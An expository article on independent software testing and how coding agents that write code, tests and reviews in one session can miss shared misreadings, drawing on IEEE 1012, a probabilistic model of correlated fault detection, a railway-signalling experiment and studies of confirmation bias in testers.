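# Independent testing in AI-assisted software development and its effect on error detection

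## What independent testing is and how AI merges it with development

Independent testing means having software checked by people who did not write it. Engineers apply it most strictly to spacecraft, submarines and other systems whose failure can kill. As in auditing or proofreading, the reason is that an author who misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again while checking the result. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little human input. With one, a single person can now produce a program, its tests and a review of both in the same session. Whether this catches fewer errors depends on what the separate tester contributed.

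### A fault, a failure and a test that misses both

Take an online shop with one delivery rule: "Delivery costs 5 euros. Orders over 50 euros ship free." Those two sentences are the specification, the statement of what the program should do. The developer reads "over 50 euros" as "50 euros or more" and writes this function:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
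```

The comparison should have been `>`. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory syllabus of an international body that certifies testers, distinguishes three things that everyday speech calls "a bug". The developer's misreading is an error. The error left a fault in the program, the wrong `>=`. A failure is the wrong behaviour that follows when the program runs. Here that happens only when an order totals exactly 50.00 euros, and the shop delivers for free when it should have charged. At 49.99 and 50.01 the program behaves correctly. Some faults never cause a failure, and this one could go unnoticed until an order came to exactly 50.00 euros.

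The developer also writes tests. A test runs the program on some input and compares the output with a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether the output is correct. In simple tests, the oracle is an expected value that the test's author typed in.

| Order total (euros) | Fee under the specification | Fee the program returns | Fee the developer's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
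| 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three tests pass. The developer was right to test 50, the input that exposes the fault, but the test misses the fault because its expected value came from the same misreading as the code.

Coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, does not reveal the problem either. The tests at 30 and 80 alone bring it to 100 percent. It would stay there even if the developer deleted every expected value and the tests called the function without checking its result, because coverage records only which code ran.

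Whether a test can catch an existing fault depends largely on where its expected value comes from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which large language models (LLMs) write or act as oracles, and classifies the oracles by what justifies their verdicts. An implementation-derived oracle takes the expected value from the existing code, so if the function returns 0 for an input of 50, the test expects 0. Such a test will catch a later change to the fee, but it cannot catch a fault that is already there. A specification-derived oracle can catch an existing fault because it takes the expected value from the written rule. In just over half of the studies, the oracles reach their verdicts without a specification.

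The delivery fee example shows a limit of that classification. The developer's wrong test is also specification-derived, in the sense that the developer would cite the rule to defend the 0. Mughal and Bilal rank kinds of authority on conceptual grounds and do not measure error rates, so their scheme does not account for the same person misreading a good source twice.

Verification means checking whether a program meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets the need. The delivery function fails verification at 50 euros. But suppose the shop's owner always wanted a 50-euro basket to ship free and phrased the rule loosely. Then the program does what the owner needs and the specification is wrong, so a tester who compares them will report a failure that no customer would complain about. The report is still useful because it prompts someone to ask the owner. The rule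 also doesn't specify whether the 50 euros count before or after a discount voucher, and a tester can't find that out by comparing the code with the rule.

### The three forms of independence in the IEEE standard

IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard for verification and validation, defines independent verification and validation in the edition approved in 2004 as work by an organisation that is "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developers (IEEE, 2005). The current edition is IEEE (2024), but NASA's *SWE-141*, the handbook page on independent checking of the agency's most important software, still sets out the same three forms of independence.

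Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. IEEE's reason is that people too close to a solution overlook subtle errors. Checkers should also use their own test and analysis tools. Where a second compiler or simulator would cost too much, they may share the developers' copy after testing it for faults that could mask faults in the product. In the shop example, a shared spreadsheet of expected fees with a wrong row at 50 would hide an error just as a shared misreading would.

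Managerial independence means that the checkers work in a separate organisation. They choose which parts of the system to examine, how and when, and they send their findings to the developers and programme management at the same time, without asking the developers for approval. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so that nobody can cut the checking short by diverting the money.

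Testing is often independent in some ways but not others. IEEE describes an "integrated" arrangement in which separately managed and funded checkers work beside the developers and comment on unfinished work, giving up some technical independence for quick feedback. The US National Academies, in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, found another mixture in the Space Shuttle programme. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the programme's management, but the programme partly funded it. Regulations and standards generally require full technical, managerial and financial independence where a failure could cause deaths or the loss of a mission.

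Separating testing from development also has drawbacks. US Air Force representatives told the National Academies that the farther checkers are from daily development, the longer their findings take to reach developers. ISTQB adds that independent testers can become a bottleneck and that developers may stop feeling responsible for quality. It also acknowledges that developers find many faults in their own code efficiently because they already know it.

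### Two workflows

With a separate tester, the delivery rule passes through two heads:

1. The developer reads the rule, writes the function and a few tests, and sees the tests pass.
2. The developer hands the program to a tester, who also has the written rule.
3. The tester reads the rule without asking how the code works, picks totals around the boundary (49.99, 50.00 and 50.01) and writes down the fee each should produce.
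4. The program returns 0 for 50.00 where the tester wrote 5, and the tester files a report.
5. The developer objects that 50 euros qualifies for free delivery, and the two of them ask the shop's owner.
6. The developer corrects the comparison, the tester runs the same test again, and only then does the tester withdraw the objection to release.

Step 3 can go wrong because two people can easily misread a phrase like "over 50" in the same way. If they do, the tester also writes 0, and the fault ships with both people's approval.

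In the merged workflow, one person and one coding agent do everything:

1. The person pastes in the rule and asks for the function. The agent writes it, with `>=`.
2. The person asks for tests. The agent's context, meaning all the text the model works from when it produces its next output, now contains the faulty function as well as the rule. The agent writes a test that expects 0 at 50 euros, runs it and reports that it passes.
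3. The person asks for a review. The context now contains a function and a passing test that match each other, and the agent reports no problems.
4. The person skims the summary and releases the function.

A current model may well read such a plain rule correctly. The danger is greater with long or vague specifications, which are easy to misread and where the mistake is hard to notice. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) explains that the order of steps matters because a language model bases each output on the text before it. If it writes faulty code first, the tests that follow can repeat the code's errors.

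The merged workflow is ordinary. A tutorial from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes sample prompts that ask its coding agent to change code, run the tests on the result and review recent changes. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the same agent, centers on the advice to supply a check, so that the agent "runs the check, reads the result, and iterates until the check passes". This is sound if the check comes from another source, but if the agent wrote it, the loop stops once the code matches the agent's own reading of the task. Anthropic is evidently aware of this, because the guide also recommends a reviewer that starts with a fresh context, "so the agent doing the work isn't the one grading it", and suggests having one session write the tests and another the code.

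*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) documents an entire session that merged development and testing. A Claude agent wrote a small operating system, the compiler, assembler and linker that build it, and the tests. The human wrote no code, and half of the 28 prompts were nudges of three words or fewer, such as "go" and "proceed". The transcript contains 113 faults in the product that the agent found and fixed, 45 of which produced no error message. Another 12 faults were in the checking tools, including commands that printed a success line after a step had already failed.

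One of those faults resembles the delivery fee example, but at the level of machine instructions. The agent's assembler dropped a number from a multiplication, so programs calculated positions in an array wrongly. The test for this feature wrote values into an array and read them back using the same wrong positions, so the two mistakes cancelled out and the test passed. The fault surfaced only when a program had to read an array written by the Linux kernel, which the agent had not produced. Monperrus writes that this kind of test checks that the code "agrees with itself". This was one session with one model, so it shows that such tests can occur but not how often. The count of 113 also excludes any faults that nobody has found yet.

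### What a separate tester brings

The tester in a software shop provided a second reading of the specification, a different method, a different motive and the authority to delay the release. Because one person provided all four, it is easy to treat them as one thing.

The second reading caught the delivery fee error. A second reading helps only to the extent that the tester interprets the rule differently from the developer, and a tester who learns the rule from the developer's explanation or from the code loses most of that difference.

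Testing by a different method can help even without a second reader. In the TinyMonOS session, the same agent that wrote the faults also wrote a test that started the whole machine and typed commands into it. That test caught an assembler fault because the machine's startup program used the affected feature, which none of the smaller tests did. A different method won't catch every fault, though. A test that orders a 50-euro basket through the real website and checks for a receipt with free delivery will also pass.

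Developers and testers have different motives, since a developer wants to finish and a tester earns credit by finding what is wrong. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) repeats an earlier writer's questions about whether a meat inspector should work for the packing house, or an auditor for the company under audit. Working closely with developers weakens a tester's motive to find faults, and the National Academies warn that checkers embedded in a development team risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". A coding agent has no career to protect, and its instructions are the closest thing it has to a motive. Those instructions are easy to change, but Anthropic cautions that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

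Authority is the component of independence that testers most often lack, although it is also the one people most often assume they have. Even managerial independence, as IEEE defines it, gives testers the right to report their findings unfiltered but no veto. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper on tests generated for individual code changes, assumes that the author of a change, "person (or machine)", decides in practice whether a test's warning counts. In the merged workflow, that decision falls to the person who wanted the function.

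A team can keep or lose each of these separately. A colleague who spots the problem at 50 euros provides an independent interpretation of the requirement, but has no authority if the developer can overrule them. A release manager may have the authority to stop anything, but can't check how the requirement was interpreted if they see only a report of passing tests. A second session of the same model, started with a fresh context and told to find faults, has a different motive and can't base its tests on the earlier code, but it may misread "over 50 euros" just as the first session did. A person who writes down the expected fees before opening any session restores a human interpretation of the requirement, but everything else remains merged with development.

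Whether AI-assisted development does away with independent testing, and whether the loss matters, therefore depends on the fault. In the delivery fee example, the answer depends on how the requirement is read. When everyone knows about a fault and management would rather ship, fresh readings make no difference unless one of the readers can stop the release.

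## The probability that two checks miss the same fault

A second check helps by catching faults that the first one missed. Suppose a developer's own review misses half of the faults in a program, and a separate tester also misses half. More than a quarter of the faults will get past both if the two checks tend to miss the same ones, and less than a quarter if they tend to miss different ones. Multiplying the two miss rates gives exactly a quarter. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that this multiplication is usually wrong and derived the term that corrects it.

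### The difficulty function

The faults that a program might contain are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and p(i) is the probability that a randomly chosen fault is fault i. One way of checking, A, might be to have one trained person read the code for half an hour. Different people will get different results, so each fault i has a probability a(i) that a randomly chosen application of A misses it. These probabilities form the difficulty function of A, which ranges from 0 for a fault that A always finds to 1 for a fault that A never finds. A second way of checking, B, has its own difficulty function, b(i).

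The share of faults that A misses overall is the average of a(i), with each fault counted in proportion to p(i). Call it mean(a).

For any single fault, assume that the two checks go wrong separately, so that A's missing fault i makes B no likelier to miss it. The chance that both miss that fault is then a(i) × b(i). This assumption is called conditional independence, because it applies to each given fault and not to faults in general. Averaging over all faults gives

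P(both miss) = mean(a × b)

The covariance of a and b measures whether they tend to be high on the same faults. It is the average of [a(i) − mean(a)] × [b(i) − mean(b)], and multiplying out the brackets turns it into mean(a × b) − mean(a) × mean(b). Rearranging gives the formula:

P(both miss) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)

The tempting multiplication is the first term, and the covariance is what it leaves out.

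Suppose half of all faults are typing slips, which each of two checks misses 10 percent of the time, and the other half are misreadings of the specification, which each misses 90 percent of the time. Each check misses 50 percent of faults on average, so multiplying the two rates predicts that 25 percent will get past both. But 1 percent of the slips and 81 percent of the misreadings get past both, which averages to 41 percent, and the covariance is +0.16. Suppose instead that the second check misses 90 percent of slips and 10 percent of misreadings. Its average is still 50 percent, so its individual score is the same as before, but only 9 percent of each kind now get past both checks, and the covariance is −0.16.

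### Repeating a method and changing it

When two people apply the same method, a and b are the same function. The covariance of a function with itself is its variance, so

P(both miss) = mean(a)² + var(a)

The variance is positive unless every fault is equally hard to find, and no real method comes close to that. Repeating a method therefore always misses more faults than multiplying the miss rates predicts, even if the two people doing the checks have never spoken to each other. In the invented example, 90 percent of the faults that survive the first check are misreadings, so a second check of the same kind misses 82 percent of the remaining faults rather than 50 percent.

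Logs from real projects show the diminishing returns of rereading code. *Human Error in the Design of a Safety-Critical System* (Shryane, 2003), a doctoral thesis on railway-signalling software, describes a project in which engineers reread the code until they found no more faults. Successive readings found 92, 5, 2 and 0 faults, but testing on a simulator then found 10 more. The decline was less steady in a second project, where four readings found 53, 3, 8 and 7 faults, although three of the last seven concerned cosmetic changes. Neither set of logs can show how many faults remained.

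The 2000 paper extends two earlier results about several versions of a program to several checks on one version. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that run separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. For each input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. They proved that the versions fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically every input. In practice, it varies. Landing an aircraft in wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air, so if one version fails there, another is more likely to fail too. Experimenters have since measured such coincident failures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that the proportion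 failing on each input depends on the method. They showed that versions could in theory fail together even less often than if they failed independently.

Mixing methods can help even without a negative covariance. The average of [a(i) − b(i)]² cannot be negative, and expanding it shows that a mixed pair's probability of missing a fault is never higher than the average of the probabilities for two applications of A and two applications of B. If those two same-method pairs do equally well, the mixed pair does better than both, unless the two methods have identical difficulty functions. If one method is much stronger, applying it twice may work better than applying each method once, even if the two methods have trouble with different faults.

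### The railway-signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with data from an experiment that Shryane, a co-author, had run with other psychologists. The experiment concerned software that controls railway points and signals and must refuse any route that would put two trains in conflict. The experimenters recruited 88 students, taught them all the basics of signalling, and trained some as checkers and the rest as testers. Checkers read the code on a screen and compared it with the signalling rules. Testers, who never saw the code, used a simulated control panel to place trains, move points and try to set routes that the software should refuse.

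Each student had 30 minutes to examine one small program and 40 minutes to examine another. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program. They took these faults from real signalling projects and chose only ones that either method could find. The model's figures use the results of 27 checkers and 36 testers. The table below gives the miss rates for Program 2, and its last column is the product of the first two for each fault.

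| Fault in Program 2 | Checkers who missed it (%) | Testers who missed it (%) | Chance that one of each both miss it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F21 | 22.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| F22 | 81.5 | 27.8 | 22.6 |
| F23 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 29.6 |
| F24 | 14.8 | 94.4 | 14.0 |
| F25 | 44.4 | 27.8 | 12.3 |
| F26 | 29.6 | 77.8 | 23.0 |
| F27 | 22.2 | 80.6 | 17.9 |
| F28 | 77.8 | 27.8 | 21.6 |
| Average | 44.0 | 49.3 | 17.9 |

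Multiplying the average miss rates of checkers and testers would give 21.7 percent. The true average is lower, about 18 percent, because the two groups tended to miss different faults (the covariance is −0.038). Checkers nearly always found F24, which almost every tester missed, and testers usually found F22 and F28, which most checkers missed. Two checkers would leave 25.3 percent of the faults and two testers 32.9 percent, compared with the 19.3 and 24.3 percent that multiplication gives. So although testers missed more faults on average, following a checker with a tester would leave fewer faults than following it with another checker.

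The tasks suggest why. Signalling code describes a train's direction over a section of track with a two-letter label, which engineers derive from the track diagram by an awkward rule. A checker has to work out these labels and reason about them to discover that the code permits two conflicting routes, whereas a tester only has to try setting both routes and see whether the panel allows it. Other faults are easier to find by checking. If the code for a route mentions an unrelated piece of track, a checker can see the reference on the page, but a tester might have to try every section in the layout to notice its effect.

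On Program 1, checkers missed 41.2 percent of the faults on average and testers missed 47.2 percent, much as before, but the covariance was slightly positive, at +0.004. One checker and one tester together would miss 19.9 percent of the faults, compared with the 19.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. That is still less than two checkers (23.5 percent) or two testers (28.2 percent) would miss. The same two methods, used by the same people, were therefore complementary on one program and roughly independent on the other.

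Shryane also analysed a larger sample from the experiment, 85 people and all 16 faults together, and found a smaller benefit, with a covariance of −0.013. Two checkers found 80 percent of the faults between them, two testers 71 percent and one of each 82 percent. The advantage of a mixed pair over two checkers was not statistically significant, even though the analysis treated thousands of overlapping pairs as separate observations, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The experiment supports replacing the second of two testers with a checker, but gives weaker support for replacing the second of two checkers with a tester.

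### Few faults, equal weights and a small task

Eight faults is a small sample for estimating a covariance. Program 2's covariance stays negative whichever single fault is left out, but Program 1's can change sign. Removing the one fault that every checker found changes it from +0.004 to −0.018, and removing instead a fault that most checkers missed and most testers found raises it to +0.021. Little can therefore be concluded from the difference between 19.9 and 19.4 percent.

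The experimenters planted only faults that both methods could find. This excluded faults that only reading can reveal, such as harmless-looking duplicate code, and faults that appear only when the software runs, such as some timing problems. Including these would probably have made the two methods look more complementary. Including faults that neither method can find, which were also left out, would have made them look less so. Shryane calls the task a "toy" one. The students had learned signalling the same day, so their miss rates are a poor guide to those of professional engineers, but the professionals' own logs also showed that the two methods tended to reveal different faults.

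The averages above count every fault equally. Users care about failures, and one fault may cause far more of them than the rest combined. The delivery-fee fault from the shop example causes a failure only on orders of exactly 50.00 euros, while a fault in the ordinary 5-euro charge would affect nearly every small order. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formula holds when p(i) stands for the share of failures that fault i causes, provided that developers correctly fix whatever a check finds. This weighting can change the results a good deal. If F23 caused half of Program 2's failures and the other seven faults shared the rest equally, a checker and a tester would leave 23 percent of the original failures. If F21 caused half instead, they would leave 11 percent.

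Realistic weights are hard to choose. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that it is usually hard to know how much removing a particular fault improves reliability, even for someone who knows a lot about the fault. An exception is when a function doesn't work at all and its frequency of use is known.

### An author who checks with the same AI system

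The experiment's design almost guaranteed conditional independence. The students worked alone, and the researchers paired their results only in the analysis, so no student could influence what another missed. In ordinary work, a second checker may read the first one's notes, or check less carefully because someone has already approved the code. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the older models to program versions that were not developed independently.

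For two checks, the adjustment is simple to write down. If a miss by A makes B likelier to miss the same fault, the chance that both miss fault i is a(i) × b(i) plus some extra amount c(i), and the formula gains a third term:

P(both miss) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b) + mean(c)

The covariance reflects which faults are hard for each method to detect, and would exist even if the checkers had no contact. The new term captures the effect of contact between them. A tester who learns the rule from the developer increases c(i), as does a coding agent that reviews code in the same session that produced it.

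In the extreme case, the second check exactly repeats the first and misses exactly the same faults. It then adds nothing, and a pair that starts with one checker on Program 2 leaves the full 44.0 percent. This figure is an inference from the model, not a result in the 2000 paper. Set beside the paper's own figures, it gives a scale for what a second check can be worth:

| What follows one checker on Program 2 | Faults that remain (%) |
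|---|---|
| An exact repeat of the first check (inference) | 44.0 |
| Another checker, working alone | 25.3 |
| A tester, if multiplication were right | 21.7 |
| A tester, given the actual miss rates | 17.9 |

The percentages describe students reading signalling code and do not transfer to AI systems, but the ordering is more useful. A review in the same session as the coding is closest to the first row, and a review in a fresh session of the same model is closer to the second. The fresh session removes the contact term but not the variance, because whatever is generally hard for the model is probably still hard for it in the review. The benefit in the last row requires a second check that is good at finding the faults the first is bad at finding. A different model or person provides this only if their difficulty function differs from that of the first check.

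Job titles are therefore a poor guide to how much an author loses by doing without a separate tester. A colleague from the test department who pastes the same code into the same AI system and passes on the answer has nearly the same difficulty function as the author. The author can get a different difficulty function by running the shop's code on last month's real orders instead of reading it.

People in separate organisations can share a difficulty too. Shryane gave 13 professional signalling engineers, from three sites and two companies, the same piece of code to complete. One line needed a delay of seven seconds, the manual's usual five plus a two-second margin for timing error. All 13 wrote five. In three other places, more than half made the same mistake. All four shared mistakes were in the routine part of the task, where the correct answer was an exception to a habit. In the short,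 unfamiliar part, everyone made mistakes but no two engineers made the same one. The engineers were writing code, not checking it, but an engineer who would have written five seconds is unlikely to object to it in someone else's work.

A few faults of this kind are enough to cancel the benefit of mixing methods. If Program 2 had a ninth fault, a misreading of the specification that every checker and tester shares, the mixed pair would miss 27.0 percent of the faults instead of 17.9, and the covariance would rise from −0.038 to −0.006. A second such fault would make the covariance positive. A person who relies on one AI system to interpret the specification, write the code and work out the expected results risks adding faults of this type, however different the later checks look. To measure the risk for a particular arrangement, a team needs miss rates for individual faults, which it can obtain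 by planting faults of its own.

Programmers who check their own work may also be at a disadvantage because of p(i), the mix of faults that the program contains. In the railway projects, engineers made mistakes with the two-letter track labels when they wrote code, and they overlooked such mistakes when they checked other people's code. Across both experimental programs, checkers missed 70.4 percent of the faults that involved these labels and 33.3 percent of the rest. Label faults made up a quarter of the total. If a programmer's weakness with labels raised that share to half, the checkers' average miss rate would rise from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, while the testers' would fall from 48.3 to 41.9 percent. Similarly, a coding agent whose reviews are weakest on the kinds of mistake it makes most often would have a higher miss rate on its own code than trials on other people's code had suggested,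 even before counting the overlap with a second check.

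## Laboratory experiments on how people choose tests

In experiments since the 1990s, people testing programs have mostly tried inputs on which they expected the program to work, a habit that researchers call positive test bias or confirmation bias. Many of the people who showed this habit were testing programs they had not written, so handing a program to somebody else is not enough to get rid of it.

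### Wason's number puzzle

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed that people tend to test a guess with examples that fit it. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and they tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples. After each one, they learned only whether it fit. Someone who suspected "even numbers that go up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" twice and announce that rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so more triples of the same kind would also have fit. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the actual rule but not the suspected one. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right at the first attempt.

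For a software tester, the belief that the program works corresponds to the suspected rule in Wason's puzzle. Orders of 30 and 80 euros are positive tests of the shop's delivery function, chosen to show that it works. An order of −10 euros, or one whose total is the word "fifty", is an attempt to make it fail. The comparison is loose because ordinary inputs can also expose faults, as a valid order of 50.00 euros does in the shop's function.

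A preference for positive tests does harm only if the tests people leave out would have found more faults. There is some evidence that they would. In *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, Causevic and colleagues (2013) studied developers in industry who wrote their tests before the code. The developers wrote significantly more positive tests than negative ones, but the negative tests were more likely to find faults.

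### Four positive tests for every challenging one

In the best-known result, testers ran about four positive tests for every test that challenged the program. Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley and colleagues report this figure in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (2005), a review of their group's experiments. The pattern appeared both in realistic testing tasks and in tasks modelled on the usual laboratory puzzles.

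*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments on functional testing, in which participants chose inputs from a description of what the program should do, without working from the code. Their expertise varied, and the most advanced were final-year and graduate students of computer science. To score the tests, the researchers sorted possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, such as all totals up to 50 euros. A test counted as positive if its input came from a valid class and negative if it came from an invalid one.

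The group also varied how detailed the testers' specification was. A minimal specification only briefly outlined the features. A "positive only" specification described what the program does with valid inputs, as the shop's two-sentence rule does. The most detailed specification also covered invalid inputs, as the shop's rule would if it added "Reject any total below zero."

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) compared levels of expertise, kinds of specification, and programs with and without faults in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*. They found strong positive test bias in every condition. Greater expertise and fuller specifications reduced it somewhat, and faults in the program sometimes increased it. The evidence is weaker for specifications than for expertise, because only one of the two experiments by Teasley and colleagues supported an effect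 of specifications.

In a second study, Leventhal and colleagues asked testers to think aloud and found that the specification largely determined which ideas they tested. Skilled computer scientists who received no specification made one up, then tested it in the same biased way. A fuller specification might therefore help. If it covers an order of −10 euros, even a tester who only confirms it line by line will try −10. This can help developers testing their own code as much as independent testers, but whoever writes the specification has to think of the awkward case.

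Later studies disagree about the effect of experience. Calikli and Bener (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, measured bias with puzzles like Wason's and found that years spent developing or testing software made no difference, and that testers did no better than developers. Researchers were the only profession with lower bias than the rest, and people with strong logical reasoning also showed less bias. These results need not contradict the earlier ones, because a graduate student may know more about testing than someone who has done it for years, and a number puzzle may not capture what a tester learns on the job. But they make it unsafe to assume that someone will look harder for failures because their job title is tester.

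### Time pressure

Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed 12 dedicated testers and identified 20 influences on whether they try to confirm that software works or try to break it. Time pressure was a major influence towards confirming, while experience encouraged testers to try to break the software. These findings rest on testers' own accounts, and testers who skip awkward cases may blame deadlines because that is the most comfortable explanation.

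Salman's doctoral thesis, *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (2019), includes an experiment on the same question with 42 graduate students at the University of Oulu in Finland. Most had almost no testing experience. They received the specification and a screenshot of MusicFone, an application that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts, and designed test cases on paper without running the program. Half had 30 minutes and three reminders of the time left, and the other half had 60 minutes without reminders.

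The experimenters called a test consistent if it checked something stated in the specification. An inconsistent test went beyond the specification, for example by checking whether the trip plan still works when the user moves to another place. Leventhal divided tests differently. If a specification requires a program to reject negative totals, a test of −10 is negative in Leventhal's scheme but consistent in Salman's. The four-to-one ratio and the Oulu results therefore describe related habits, but their sizes are not comparable.

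To score a student's bias, the experimenters compared the tests with a master list of 18 consistent and 50 inconsistent ones:

z = c/18 − ic/50

Here c and ic are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests that the student wrote. A student with six consistent tests and two inconsistent ones scores 0.33 − 0.04 = 0.29. All 42 students scored above zero, but the formula makes zero hard to reach. A student who writes five of each kind still scores 0.18, and zero requires almost three inconsistent tests for every consistent one. The plain counts are better evidence of bias, and they also indicate it.

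| Question in the Oulu experiment | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Did students write more consistent than inconsistent tests? | Yes (p < 0.001) | r = 0.60, large |
| Did the numbers of each kind differ between the hurried and unhurried groups? | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | D = 0.69 |
| Did hurried students have higher bias scores? | No (p = 0.87) | d = −0.36, small and in the opposite direction |
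| Did hurried students feel more pressed for time? | Yes (p = 0.001) | r = 0.47, medium |

The time limit clearly put students under more pressure. The hurried students gave their sense of time pressure a median rating of 83 out of 100, against 55 for those who had an extra half hour. The unhurried students used the extra time mainly to confirm more of the specification. As a group, they wrote 21 more consistent tests than the hurried students but only 2 more inconsistent ones. Teachers had encouraged the students in every lecture to think of inconsistent tests, so neither time nor instruction did much to change their habit of writing mostly consistent ones.

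The experiment had only 21 students in each group, which gave it roughly an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of time pressure. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated it three times, twice at outside sites, and analysed all four experiments together. In the pooled results, the students and testers again showed significant bias, and this time time pressure significantly increased it. The pooled result deserves more weight than the first experiment alone. But the results varied from site to site, and the researchers could not link the variation to any site feature they had recorded, so it is hard to say how much a deadline would matter in a particular company.

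Salman and colleagues suggest leaving the consistent tests to automation so people can spend their limited time on the inconsistent ones. AI could in principle help with both kinds. In *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, Salman, Waseem and colleagues (2025) examined ChatGPT's test designs for confirmation bias and proposed a system of several AI agents to counter it.

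Hurrying also has advantages when more than one person does the testing. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of research on deadlines, describes an experiment in which hurried testers found fewer faults each but more per hour. The difference in faults per tester could have been chance. According to the review, the experimenters calculated that several hurried testers together could find 71 percent more faults for the same total effort, although somebody would then have to sort out the duplicate reports. The gain comes from adding people who overlook different things, whether or not any of them is free of bias.

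### Measured bias and faults in company software

The experiments described so far counted tests. Gul Calikli and Ayse Bener instead asked whether developers who show more confirmation bias also produce software with more faults. They measured bias with Wason's number puzzle and a second puzzle about cards. In the card puzzle, four cards on a table show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The right answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break it.

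Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, compared developers' confirmation bias scores with fault records from ten releases of a telecommunications company's software. They grouped developers who had worked on the same files and calculated the share of each group's files that contained faults. The bias measures accounted for about 42 percent of the variation in this share among 124 groups. The groups were overlapping combinations of fewer than 20 developers, so one developer with a high bias score and a difficult part of the system could affect dozens of the data points.

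A larger study by Calikli and Bener (2013), *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*, covered five datasets from two companies. They trained a statistical model to predict which files contained faults, using only the developers' bias scores. The model identified between 60 and 93 percent of the faulty files, about as well as models that used measures of the code itself. In the dataset where it found 60 percent, it also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the fault-free files. The 93 percent came from a dataset of 63 files, of which only about three were faulty.

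The scoring method allows other explanations for the results. For each bias measure, a file received the lowest and highest scores among the developers who had worked on it. The dataset with the 60 percent result had 1,481 files but only four developers, who could form at most 15 different groups, so its files had at most 15 different sets of bias scores. A model could do well on such data by learning whose files tend to contain faults, whatever the reason. For example, if the company gives the hardest work to one developer, that developer's files will probably have more faults even if the developer reasons perfectly.

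In the same dataset, more than half of the bias measures correlated at 0.70 or higher with churn, which is how much and how often developers change a file. Frequently changed files tend to have more faults. They also tend to be edited by more developers, and adding a person to a group can raise its highest score but never lower it. Calikli and Bener list company culture, development methods and release frequency as other possible causes of faults, and note that their puzzles may partly measure intelligence.

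*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the field, nonetheless concludes that confirmation bias in testing "increases production defects", meaning faults that reach customers. These correlations cannot establish that, because nobody assigned developers at random to be more or less biased, or gave developers with different scores the same program to write. Hegde, in *Cognitive Heuristics in Software Engineering*, examined testing more directly by measuring both the bias of testers and the quality of their work. Testers with low bias got better results overall, but they may have been better at testing for other reasons. A stronger experiment would train randomly chosen developers to look for evidence against their own beliefs, and then count the faults in their later work.

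Counting the faults that testers report can also be misleading. In the telecommunications company, testers who reported more faults during testing also tended to let more through to customers (correlation 0.82). Every tester whose card choices showed a consistent attempt to disprove the rule had reported fewer faults than average. Calikli and Bener suggest that some testers received code with more faults, so they both found more and missed more. To compare testers fairly, researchers need to have them test the same program.

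### Few comparisons of authors with other testers

Ideally, an experiment comparing authors with separate testers would have some people test a program they had written and others test the same program without having written it. Both groups would have the same specification, time and faults to find. Few such experiments exist, and the best-known studies with a similar design address a different question.

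In courses where students write both a program and its tests, a researcher can run every student's tests on every classmate's program. Edwards and Shams (2014), in *Do Student Programmers All Tend to Write the Same Software Tests?*, did this with 101 programs from a data-structures course. The students' tests covered on average 95.4 percent of the branches in their own programs, but detected only 13.6 percent of the faults found across the class. About 90 percent of the test sets closely resembled one another and mostly checked expected, mainstream behaviour.

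The 13.6 percent is the average detection rate across all the students' faults, so it does not distinguish how well students tested their own programs from how well they tested their classmates'. The similarity of the tests is better evidence of what can be gained by having someone other than the author test a program. If two students would try nearly the same inputs, swapping programs gives each of them little more than a second reading of the assignment.

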